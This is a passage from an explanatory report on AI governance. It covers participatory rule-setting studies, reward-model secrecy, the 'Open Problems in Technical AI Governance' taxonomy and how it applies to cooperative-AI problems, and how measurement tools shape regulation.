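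Google DeepMind used small discussion groups instead. Nahema Marchal and Gabriel described a study with participants from four groups that the researchers considered marginalised in the United States, including women and African Americans. The participants' rules differed in important ways from those developers had used, and they said the process made them feel empowered. But the company's researchers turned the discussions into rules. The audience asked how legitimate the process could be when a leading AI developer ran it, and the speakers acknowledged doubts about whether private companies should lead democratic projects.

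Technical work such as a better voting rule can make a consultation more accurate, but it would not remove those doubts. A company that runs its own consultation chooses the participants and the questions, and it can ignore an answer it dislikes unless governance makes the result binding through a law or contract. Outsiders may not know what the company did. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told the workshop that companies keep most of their reward models secret, which makes it hard to investigate the assumptions behind them.

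### A category for technical work that supports governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, keeps the distinction between technical and non-technical work but counts some technical work as governance. The paper describes how technical work can help governments and other decision-makers by showing where a problem needs a rule, providing information for choosing between rules, and making a rule possible to enforce or obey. Its co-authors include Lewis Hammond, who later led the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks.

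The 2025 version sorts open problems by what decision-makers need to do and by the part of AI development involved: data, computing power, models or deployment. Decision-makers need to assess systems, give outsiders access to them, verify claims about them and keep them secure. They also need to turn general goals into concrete standards and monitor the industry as a whole. The scheme excludes work that directly improves the performance or safety of AI systems unless that work supports governance.

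The table applies these criteria to problems discussed in the earlier documents. The classification is an interpretation, since Reuel and colleagues did not design their scheme for multi-principal problems.

| Problem | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|
| Checking whether rival firms finished their safety tests | Verification |
| Finding out whether a network of agents is dangerous | Assessment of models |
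| Giving several institutions joint control of one system | Security, under "shared model governance" |
| Checking whether the people who rate a model's answers represent everyone it affects | Assessment of data |
| Training agents to bargain better | Usually outside, because it improves the agents directly |
| Using AI to help governments negotiate | Outside, as a use of AI by the public sector |
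| Deciding how much surgeons', nurses' and patients' wishes count | Outside, because the decision is not technical |

The category of technical AI governance works well for technology that helps people check or enforce an agreement. It is less suited to technology that helps them reach one, which is a large part of cooperative AI. A funder that supported only technical AI governance would probably pay for a way to verify an agreement between two laboratories, but not for an AI mediator that helped them negotiate it.

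Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code are hard to classify. Reuel and colleagues define governance broadly enough to include norms and the means of holding companies accountable, so a program that enforced a promise between two firms might count as governance even without a regulator. The same program would not count if a firm used it only to make its agent a better negotiator. A funder can ask applicants about their purpose, but someone classifying finished research may find no clear answer.

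Reuel and colleagues accept much of what Critch and Gabriel say about the limits of technical work. They write that hardware for monitoring powerful computers could reveal what the largest AI developers are doing, but warn that it could also subject people who use such computers legitimately to unreasonable surveillance. They also caution against "techno-solutionism", or relying only on technical fixes for complex social problems. Some problems may mainly need other solutions, such as giving the countries affected by AI a say in international decisions about it.

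They also take no position on which governance proposals are desirable. They contrast technical AI governance, which uses technical work to carry out governance, with sociotechnical work, which treats society and technology as a single system, and they consider the two complementary. A practical advantage of their approach is that engineers can develop ways to verify compliance with a rule while politicians are still arguing about whether to adopt it.

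But the available tools can also influence which rules politicians adopt. The European Union's threshold for training computation is a likely example. A model's capabilities are what matter to the public, but computation is much easier to measure in advance, which probably helps explain the choice. Engineers who develop one measurement before another may therefore affect what governments regulate, even if they take no position on the regulation.
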